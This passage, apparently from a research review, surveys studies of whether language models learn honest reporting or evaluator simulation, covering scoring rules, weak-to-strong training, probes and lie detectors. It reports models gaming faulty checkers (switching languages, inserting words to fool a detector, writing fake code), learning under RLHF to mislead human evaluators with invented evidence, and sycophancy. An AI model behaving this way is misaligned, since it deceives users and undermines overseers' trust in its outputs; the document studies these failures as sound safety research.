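| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The added reward roughly halved the error on unfamiliar tasks, but that error was still seven times as large as the error on the familiar task. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 1.

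Calibration error doesn't measure whether a model can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A model that is right 56 per cent of the time could state a confidence of 0.56 for every answer and have no calibration error. Damani and colleagues also estimated how likely the model is to give a correct answer more confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.69 on the familiar task and 0.68 on the unfamiliar ones, so this ability carried over almost completely, although the general level of the model's confidence did not. For a model trained on mathematics, the result fell from 0.67 to 0.60.

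All of these questions have an answer key, so a model would earn the same reward whether it reported its confidence that its answer matched the key or its confidence that its answer was true.

### Five rules with the same best report

A proper scoring rule determines the best report but not what a model learns from being scored. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one model, with 120 billion parameters, to forecast news events under five strictly proper rules. They kept the starting model, the 7,076 training questions and the number of training steps the same. Besides the Brier and logarithmic rules, they used the spherical rule and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near one half. They then tested each model on 965 other questions:

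| Training reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds each, the logarithmic models' calibration error ranged from 0.031 to 0.063. The logarithmic models even had a slightly lower average Brier penalty than the models trained on the Brier rule, 0.1651 against 0.1662. A statistical breakdown of the errors gave a more stable result. The Brier models' forecasts carried more information about the outcomes, while the logarithmic models' had less systematic bias and less random variation.

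The training procedure can explain these differences, even though the best report is the same under all five rules. For each question the model produces eight forecasts, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose an event happens. Raising the forecast from 0.05 to 0.15 improves the score by 0.18 under the Brier rule and by 1.10 under the logarithmic rule. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the score by 0.09 and 0.18. The improvement at the low end therefore counts twice as much as the one in the middle under the Brier rule, but six times as much under the logarithmic rule. A real network makes some errors, and the rule influences where it makes them. The rule would not matter in the end if training were unlimited and the network were able to give the best report on every question.

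Other details of training can change which report is best. Many versions of this procedure also divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups and fixed evidence, this has the same effect as dividing the believed probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to one.

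Take a model with a belief of 0.7 whose forecasts all lie close to 0.7. Under the Brier rule, the spread of its scores is proportional to 0.6 if the event happens and to 1.4 if it does not. Training then pushes the forecasts towards

(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) ≈ 0.84.

Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.92, so the model becomes increasingly overconfident. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the proper scoring rule's incentive.

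In these cases, training fails to produce the best report on checkable questions. Even if it always succeeded, the honest reporter and the simulator would still score equally well.

### Longer horizons and logical consistency

Forecasting seems to offer a direct test of transfer, since developers could train a model on events that resolve within weeks and test it on events that take years. Turtel and colleagues trained and tested on horizons of 7 to 90 days, so their results don't show how a model performs at longer horizons than it trained on. Testing a five-year horizon requires either waiting five years or using a model trained on no text from the last five years.

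Researchers have tested other kinds of transfer. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that a model trained on questions generated from news stories also did well on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 questions about events up to April 2025 and tested it on events from the next four months. It was competitive with much larger commercial models, and its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. According to Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, it has not been tested in expert tournaments or with real money at stake.

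Chandak and colleagues measured the logical consistency of long-term predictions and found large improvements. An event with a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2030 must have at least a 30 per cent chance of happening by 2040, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Anyone can check today whether a forecaster follows these rules, and if it breaks one, at least one of its probabilities must be wrong.

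A forecaster can be consistent and still badly wrong. If the true chance of an event is 0.1, a forecaster that gives the event 0.9 and its opposite 0.1 is consistent, but its expected Brier penalty is 0.73, compared with 0.09 for an accurate forecast. Consistency is also a poor test of honesty, because a simulator will pass if the evaluator it simulates has consistent opinions, and an honest reporter will fail if its own beliefs conflict. Consistency checks can still be useful as Christiano intended, by adding a constraint on a model that also has to give accurate answers elsewhere.

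Even with longer horizons, the questions would still be limited to those with clear answers. Chandak and colleagues took each answer word for word from a news article and discarded 60 per cent of the candidate questions at the first check, usually because the article did not clearly settle the answer. Turtel and colleagues also left out questions without a clear resolution. Training on the remaining questions rewards a model for predicting what the press will report, much as the bet on North Korea's missile rewarded traders for predicting an official confirmation. A model could do well on all of them and still, when asked whether somebody will tamper with a camera, give the probability that a newspaper will report the tampering.

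## What do models learn when evaluators make mistakes?

The easy-to-hard experiments used correct training labels. When some labels are wrong, an evaluation simulator would repeat the evaluator's mistakes, and an experimenter who knows the right answers can count how many of those mistakes a trained model repeats.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of a human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they trained a much more capable model, the student, on those labels. If the student becomes more accurate than its teacher, this is *weak-to-strong generalization*. To find out how accurate the student could have been, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure is the share of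 the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (copy trained on correct labels − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no questions the teacher gets 60 right, the student 70 and the copy 80. The student has then recovered half of the gap. A perfect simulator of the teacher would recover none of it.

On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model. When predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40 per cent when teacher and student were closer in size.

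Some of the benchmark answers had probably appeared in GPT-4's training text, which may have made them easier to elicit. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a similar test with image models that had never seen a category label. The teacher classified 56.6 per cent of images correctly. The better of two students trained on the teacher's labels reached 64.2 per cent, and the same student reached 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels. The teacher's labels were thus enough for the student to close 41.5 per cent of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels, so remembered answers cannot be the whole explanation.

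The students copied some mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right. In the example, suppose the student agrees with the teacher on 78 of the 100 questions. Since it gets 70 right, it must share 54 of the teacher's correct answers and 24 of the teacher's 40 mistakes. Some overlap would occur without imitation. If the copy trained on correct labels made its 20 mistakes independently of the teacher's, about 8 would be mistakes the teacher also made.

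Students also seemed to learn the task before they learned the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

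To reduce the copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered on the language benchmarks rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent, mostly because the student repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The term helped little, and sometimes hurt, when teacher and student were close in size. It also reinforces whichever answer the student already gives the highest probability, so it would not help if that answer were the evaluator's verdict.

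Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who expects honesty to generalise. How far the result extends depends on the kinds of mistakes the students faced.

### Why the pattern of errors matters

Burns and colleagues also compared different kinds of error at the same error rate. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions, using the labels from one classifier (the teacher) to train another (the student). The teacher used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its judgements exactly, and the student ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher. When they instead trained the student on correct labels with some flipped at random, it became far more accurate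 than its labels. When they added random errors to the first teacher's labels, the student filtered out those errors but kept the teacher's systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as the teacher's original labels.

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derive an exact rule for a simple kind of student, one that fits the labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows. The student's squared error is the error it would have with correct labels plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. In one of their examples, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This happens if the student would have an error of 2 with correct labels, the teachers' error has parts of size 1 and 4, and the student can represent only the smaller part in the first world and only the larger part in the second.

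Under this rule, a student that could represent every part of the teacher's error would learn all of it, so a student avoids errors only when it cannot represent them. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copy less of the teacher's error. But the rule does not cover the training of a whole network. There, a larger model may already represent the right answer so clearly that it learns to give that answer after a little training, before it learns the errors.

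Li and Cai also prove that developers cannot always tell from unlabelled data whether training on a teacher's labels will help. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, teacher labels and student predictions. In one world, a student trained by the first teacher has a squared error 3 lower than that teacher's, and in the other its error is 1 higher than the teacher's. A few correct labels can show whether training helps, but developers have no such labels for unresolvable questions.

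Evaluators' mistakes are seldom random. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) attributes them to failures of reasoning and to social biases. A model's own mistakes have patterns too. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learned to add longer numbers by training on its own answers, and its mistakes did more harm than random wrong labels at similar accuracy. *SIMIT* (2026) explains why: errors unrelated to the question leave the best solution unchanged even when fairly common, but errors on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes.

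Better training on weak labels may not close the gap completely. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that, under common assumptions, both training on weak labels directly and refining them first leave an error that cannot be removed. An ideal procedure would do better, but it might be too slow to run.

### Errors in a reward

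Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and a checker rewards those it accepts. A wrong entry in the answer key then matters only if the model sometimes gives that wrong answer, as *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out. If the key lists 47 for a sum that equals 46, a model that never answers 47 receives no reward for the error.

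*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments that replaced the correct answer to each of a random selection of questions with the model's most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30 per cent made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70 per cent replaced, but they got worse at graph problems with 50 per cent replaced, as did Llama models.

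*Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this tolerance for random errors with one number, the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The number is 0.5 for a checker that accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Errors mainly slow learning down as long as the number is positive, but if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate the model's output.

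This rule fails when the errors follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimals, using a correct checker to which they had deliberately added errors. Rejecting some correct answers only delayed learning, even when the checker rejected every answer written in English. In that case, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that got past the language detector.

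Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker passed answers that were merely close, accuracy stopped improving well below its usual level, and by about the fiftieth step the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Passing any answer that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. When the word was "python", the model began to write fake computer code ending in an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers in which each word tends to appear. Rewarding a word does limited harm if the answers containing it tend to be better than average, but rewarding a common word that tends to appear in bad answers destroys the model's accuracy.

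The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much its errors harmed the models. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The checker then made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up worse.

A correct checker at one step in ten mostly fixed the cases where accuracy had levelled off, but preventing the collapse took one at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker and combined it with correct answers. Once the faulty checker accepts every answer, it rewards them all equally, so only the correct checker still affects what the model learns. This auditing is more demanding than the random audits of forecasters, because answers that the correct checker skipped still earned a misleading reward, whereas forecasters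 earned nothing on unchecked questions.

### Learning to convince people

People, too, accept wrong answers for predictable reasons, such as a confident tone or a plausible quotation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a *reward model* usually learns to predict people's judgements and then supplies the reward. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and one on judgements of such arguments.

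The other task was programming. Because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Afterwards, people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness had barely improved, but approval had risen:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
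|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

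The story results have not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model never saw the story, so a model with little chance of answering correctly could still earn more reward by sounding convincing. When they repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

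When Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in the original experiment, so the cuts do not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human evaluations. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

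Evaluators often lack information, but a model that has read only part of a story lacks it too, so it cannot withhold it. A test of honesty would give the model the whole story and the evaluator only part of it, which neither team tried. The programming experiment comes closer, because the model usually saw the whole problem while its reward depended on two easy tests. But the experiment's code cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to judge.

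### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favour answers that affirm the user's views over more accurate ones. An honest reporter would change its answer to a factual question only if the user's opinion were evidence about the fact. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views in existing preference data.

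Training can magnify a slight preference of this kind. Suppose that people choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55 per cent of the time. A standard reward model represents this as a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In a common form of RLHF, the best policy multiplies the original odds of an answer by e^(reward advantage/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer rise by a factor of about 7.4. A model that gave that answer half the time before training would give it 88 per cent of the time afterwards.

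It is less certain that this happened in commercial assistants. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), some kinds of sycophancy get stronger after such training, but the evidence is mostly observational and does not separate the possible causes. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the paper's explanation as being that the reward model rewards agreement in itself because agreement and high reward already go together in the original model's answers.

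An AI evaluator can introduce the same bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma compared responses using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Developers can forbid positive weights for undesirable behaviours, but only for those they thought to list. Checking whether evaluators agree may not reveal the bias either, because they may share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes this point about strain from shared working conditions, which could push many people's judgements in the same direction.

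Sycophancy is therefore good evidence that models can learn what evaluators like. It is weaker evidence that they learn a full evaluation simulator, because flattering every user is much cruder than agreeing with a user's false claim only if the evaluator would accept it.

### Describing the evaluator

Harris and colleagues describe the evaluator in the prompt, a method they call *evaluation-conditioned training*. In their arithmetic experiment, it cut agreement with wrong sums from 47.9 to 21.6 per cent and raised overall accuracy from 51.5 to 73.8 per cent.

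The untrained model already agreed with 47.4 per cent of wrong sums, so the faulty reward did not create the problem. The reward did not correct it either, because a model that could not tell how suggestible the evaluator was received as much reward on average for agreeing with a wrong sum as for rejecting it. Randomly assigned descriptions of the evaluator left agreement at 47.6 per cent, whereas accurate ones let the model predict when rejecting a wrong sum would bring more reward.

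Three of the nine runs failed to learn from accurate descriptions. If agreement stayed at 47.4 per cent in those three, it averaged about 9 per cent in the other six. The method can evidently work well, but a developer without an answer key would struggle to tell whether a run had succeeded.

For the second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on slanted political writing. Each prompt named one of four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. After training, they asked for an unbiased perspective, which had never appeared in the training data. An AI grader judged whether the model treated opposing positions evenly:

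| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.0% |
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Trained with accurate descriptions | 64.8% |

Slanted training lowered the model's even-handedness by 32.2 percentage points, and accurate descriptions restored 15.0 of them, a little under half. A developer who wanted only even-handedness would have done better not to train the model, although the untrained model refused more requests. The method makes sense when training on flawed feedback also teaches something the developer needs. The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training texts, so Harris and colleagues treat the result as only a rough indication.

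Harris and colleagues also discuss two objections. Developers may describe their evaluators inaccurately, though the paper argues that describing feedback correctly is easier than giving perfect feedback. A model may also treat a description as a clue to which real evaluator is judging it, and ignore a description of an evaluator that doesn't exist. These problems are worse for unresolvable questions. The arithmetic evaluator's only fault was a willingness to reward agreement, which a single number could describe. But someone watching the SmartVault's camera may never reward agreement and still not know that the picture is false. A model could simulate the strictest such person and still report that the diamond is safe.

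### Could stronger models copy more?

The students' partial copying is evidence against the idea that training simply produces a simulator of whoever supplied the labels, but they had limited data and made few passes through it. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on a teacher's labels would produce perfect imitation and recover none of the performance gap. Their prediction agrees with the theorem on learnable mistakes and with the earlier calculation of how much an honest reporter loses when evaluators make predictable errors. Most of the later experiments also used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which may not have learned patterns that a more capable model would.

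The teachers' mistakes may also have been unusually hard to imitate. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, but the students had no comparable body of examples showing how small language models go wrong. Burns and colleagues warn that future models could find human mistakes much easier to predict. *HumanDec* (2026) offers some support from image recognition, where models trained on people's labels predicted human choices better than models trained on correct labels in all 36 comparisons. They also better predicted which wrong category people would choose.

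Predicting a particular person's views is harder. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the demographic details and personality traits of 391 people in the UK. None of the models could reproduce what those people thought about three discussion topics, or how reading online comments changed their views. An evaluation simulator's task is easier, because it learns from many examples of its evaluator's judgements and has to predict nothing else about the evaluator.

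Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by making the teacher's label trivial to predict. They changed every prompt so that the speaker gave that label as an opinion and asked what the student thought. Students had recovered about 20 per cent of the gap on the original tasks with ordinary training and 80 per cent with the confidence term. Adding the opinion reduced those figures to 0.2 per cent and 4.6 per cent.

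## Do methods that read internal states follow the truth?

The weak-to-strong students that copied a stated opinion may still have represented the right answers internally. Researchers also look for answers in a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers pass on while it processes text. The honest reporter and the evaluation simulator can give identical answers in training, but they compute them differently.

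To train a probe, researchers usually run statements they know to be true or false through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight to each activation, without changing the model, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. Such a probe is too simple to carry out a person's reasoning about the SmartVault's video. But if the model's activations already represent what a person would conclude, the probe can read that as easily as the truth. A probe is therefore another reporter that could simulate the evaluator. Its simplicity rules this out only if the model doesn't represent the evaluator's opinion, and a model that has learned to predict what people write probably does.

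### Searching without labels

A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid evaluators' mistakes by training a probe with no labels at all. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

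(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 meets this condition, but its second term is 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which in this example gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

The loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on each test set, although they also describe a way to decide without labels.

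Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with correct labels. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. CCS was evidently not just reading what the model was about to say. But the model may not have been imitating the errors, because starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had much the same effect on it.

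Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth. For example, a probe that sets p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of words, and does the reverse for the rest, has a loss of exactly zero, the same as a perfect truth probe. As with the two reporters, only the inductive bias of training can favor one probe over the other.

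Their experiments suggest that the bias is towards whatever is most prominent in the activations. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, CCS and two other unsupervised methods could no longer distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes distinguished the two words perfectly. When the prompt instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted her opinion. However, a probe could do this simply by detecting whether the word for her opinion matched the proposed answer.

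A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Its prompts showed her deliberately misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but were accurate on other topics. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. Testing such a probe only on other topics would not have revealed these errors.

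### Models trained to err

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied errors that a model makes itself, rather than errors it predicts for a character. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In Bob's arithmetic, a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, so 34 + 25 = 69 is true and 34 + 25 = 59 is false.

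A probe trained only on Alice's questions could learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. On Bob's questions, these can differ. The researchers scored probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the AUROC gap between following Bob's answers and following the truth.

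Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53 and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between them. CCS recovered 54 per cent. The advantage of an unsupervised method like CCS is that it can also learn from questions nobody can label, but CCS recovered only 15 per cent when it was trained on all the questions.

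Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer whose probe performs nearly as well on the training questions as the best layer's probe. This rule is usable in practice because it needs no labels for Bob's questions.

These results are encouraging, but the experimenters had made sure that there was something to find by training each model to answer the same kinds of question correctly in contexts marked with a name. A model may not represent the truth as accessibly on questions for which it has never received correct labels.

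Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, used a setup closer to the SmartVault. They wrote short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description of itself contains the word "Diamond". A robber might swap the diamond for an equally hard rock while the other two measurements return false readings. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds, with reliable labels only for simple programs without successful tampering.

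Four techniques did much better than simple baselines on this task. One trained a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed. The idea was that failed tampering leaves inconsistent evidence and may resemble successful tampering inside the model. The same technique did best on a set of stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, though it was far from perfect. Some simpler probes ranked successful deception above real success on those stories. On a fourth dataset, which asked whether programs that passed all their tests were correct, no technique closed much of the gap.

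The correct labels for the vault came from running the code, but those for the stories came from asking GPT-4 whether the AI had really made its profit. A detector that did well on the stories had therefore learned to predict GPT-4's answers.

### Harder tests

These early studies mostly used small models and datasets in which truth was either the most noticeable feature or competed with a deliberately added one. Canavan and colleagues (February 2026) ran broader tests on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without further training after pretraining. They gave each method unlabelled examples of the target task, labelled examples of an easier task, or both.

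Some methods only prompted the model. The most elaborate was *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels some examples, then sees those labelled examples while labelling more, repeating this for several rounds. Others were probes, including CCS, another trained on comparisons between numbers, and a third that used the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most (the first principal component). Canavan and colleagues also tried combining the CCS loss with the easy labels, and pooling the scores of 128 or 256 probes.

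In the arithmetic test described earlier, a professor's opinion sharply cut most methods' accuracy. Rewriting a solution in another tense did even less harm than adding extra punctuation, usually lowering accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the damage depends on how noticeable the feature is to the model.

Two further datasets contained competing features without any planted remark. One had political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method tracked leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and all but the pooled principal-component probes still agreed more with the leaning labels when the prompt was about factual correctness. The 8-billion-parameter model may not have encoded whether many of these claims were true, so this result is stronger evidence that the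 methods don't respond to the question than that they fail to find information the model has. The other dataset had comments from a news site. When the prompt was about sexual explicitness, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

Training examples can also be lopsided. A developer looking for malicious commands will mostly have harmless ones, so Canavan and colleagues built training sets in which 99 or 100 per cent of the command sequences were safe. No method had an AUROC above 0.75 with these sets except the probe trained on comparisons between numbers, which does not use these examples. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

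CCS also did worse when every arithmetic solution in its training set was correct. The "Yes" text is then always the true one, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation removes information about truth as well as about the word. But CCS did at least as well when trained on only wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set, although by the same reasoning it should have done worse.

The last test mixed arithmetic solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low ones to incorrect solutions and intermediate ones to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this with the ratio

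½ Var(arithmetic scores) / Var(all scores),

where the two kinds of question have equal weight in the denominator. If every political claim received the average arithmetic score, the ratio would be 1. If the political scores were spread out exactly like the arithmetic ones, it would be 0.5. No method reached 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. The methods were about as confident about claims with no right answer as about sums, so their confidence would not warn a developer that a question was beyond the model.

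Pooling probes and adding easy labels helped in some cases but not reliably. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a remedy that targets prominent features unrelated to knowledge, but this remedy made no appreciable difference to the results of the professor test.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, and their models answered without reasoning step by step. Fine-tuning or step-by-step reasoning might improve the results. The tests also favored the methods in two ways. The researchers used correct labels to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", and they read the layer where CCS had worked best on unmodified arithmetic. A developer interested in unresolvable questions could do neither on those questions.

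### Labels that predict one another

One method that fine-tunes the model is *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, but it relies on the same hope as CCS, that true answers fit together better than false ones. Its score for a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(label | question, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

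where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose there are four claims to label. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If it gives each a probability of 0.6, the sum is −2.04. Calling every claim true would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked correct.

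Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. It fixes any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which lets it recover from a bad start, but it does this less often over time. Finally, the model trains on the resulting labels.

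Training on ICM's labels worked as well as training on correct labels for questions about common misconceptions and for checking arithmetic. It worked better than training on crowd workers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet scored about as well on average when trained with ICM labels as with human ones. With ICM labels, it did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

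ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it, in which the researchers preferred poems that mention the sun but didn't tell the model. ICM can find only concepts that already come naturally to the model. Truth is probably one of these, but so is what an educated person would say. A consistent evaluator's verdicts would also pass every check for contradictions, whether or not they are true.

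According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description if the pretrained model serves as the prior. ICM would then choose between honest answers and an evaluator's answers by picking whichever the pretrained model can describe more briefly. The arguments about simplicity did not settle which one that is. Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM, but they did test bootstrapping, which earlier work had found to produce similarly accurate labels with much less compute. Its answers to factual questions followed political leaning.

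### Lie detectors and the problem of belief

A probe for truth needs true and false statements, but a lie detector needs statements that the model believes to be false, so the experimenters have to know what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. It may still believe that the sky is blue, it may now believe that it is green, or it may have learned the sentence as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and for most of them found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

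The experimenters therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some of these models, for instance, assume the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. The experimenters kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks. For example, translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French requires choosing masculine or feminine forms. In 60 per cent of such cases, models trained from the older version of Qwen used the gender they had been trained to assume. For the newer version, the figure was 78 per cent.

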